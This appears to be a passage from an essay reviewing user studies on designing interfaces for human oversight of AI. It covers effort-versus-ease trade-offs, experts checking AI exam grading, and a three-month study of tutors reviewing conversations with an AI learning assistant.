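The conjoint experiment suggests that cues do little for people who do not already have doubts. Overseers with subject expertise are more likely to have such doubts, and for the right reasons, so cited sources may help experts more than novices. However, the experiment did not compare the two groups.

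### Ease against effort

Designs that make people check can be unpopular. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people over-relied on the AI less when they used designs that they found more difficult and liked and trusted less. The researchers compare this to teaching, where students have preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but actually learned more from active ones. A company that chose an oversight tool by user satisfaction might reject the version that catches the most errors.

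The dislike is partly justified, because the extra effort takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 outputs adds 50 minutes to a working day. If four of those outputs are wrong and the wait helps the overseer catch one more of them, catching that error takes 50 minutes. That may be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for office memos.

But users' dislike of a design does not prove that it works. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues rated the combination of both sets of questions most helpful, though it did not significantly improve their feedback. They found the questions about assumptions less mentally demanding than the combination, and these questions also led to the fewest missed errors in the unadjusted figures. On the LSAT questions, the model-written explanations received the highest ratings for clarity and understanding and also produced the best results.

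Ease of use therefore seems to conflict most with careful checking in designs that add work, such as delays and compulsory questions. A design that makes the same check easier can both please people and improve their decisions, as a quoted clause or a well-placed heat map does. The critiques and debates discussed earlier also help most when the overseer can quickly test what the AI points out.

*Shorter and Simpler* offers another possible exception. In an experiment with 194 people who asked Google Gemini about four health topics, letting them customise its answers gave them a greater sense of control. The study reports that customisation can increase satisfaction and the intention to check facts. But it can also make the answers seem more credible, and people tend not to check answers they find credible.

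### Three months with an oversight interface

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and an overseer who tolerates a design for that long may not tolerate it after weeks of use. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. Some preferred to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though these may not be the ones the AI graded incorrectly.

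*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a later study by some of the same researchers, followed eight tutors through three months of real oversight work. The tutors taught a university statistics course in which 159 students could use an AI learning assistant. Each week, every tutor had to review at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant and comment on its behaviour. The tutors found this repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

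In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with colleagues, send messages to students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

Tutors liked the filter because it let them concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating. This may keep people attentive, but they could miss errors in dull conversations. Seven of the eight tutors said they felt a greater sense of mastery after the changes. Sharing conversations gave them a feeling of community, but in questionnaires all but one rated the work as equally or less social than before. The researchers suspect that the new feature made tutors notice how little contact the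 work offered. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so the ratings could also reflect the end of a busy semester. The researchers did not count errors, so we cannot tell whether oversight improved when the work became more satisfying.

The tutors still doubted that they had an impact after they got the new interface. The researchers conclude that a better interface can't replace a working connection between overseers' comments and the system's behaviour. Such a connection would also help overseers learn, because they would find out which of their objections had been right.

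The tutors also did not share a clear idea of how the assistant should behave, a problem separate from the interface. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another. A different tutor used the save button to set conversations aside and ask the teaching assistants or other tutors for guidance on them.
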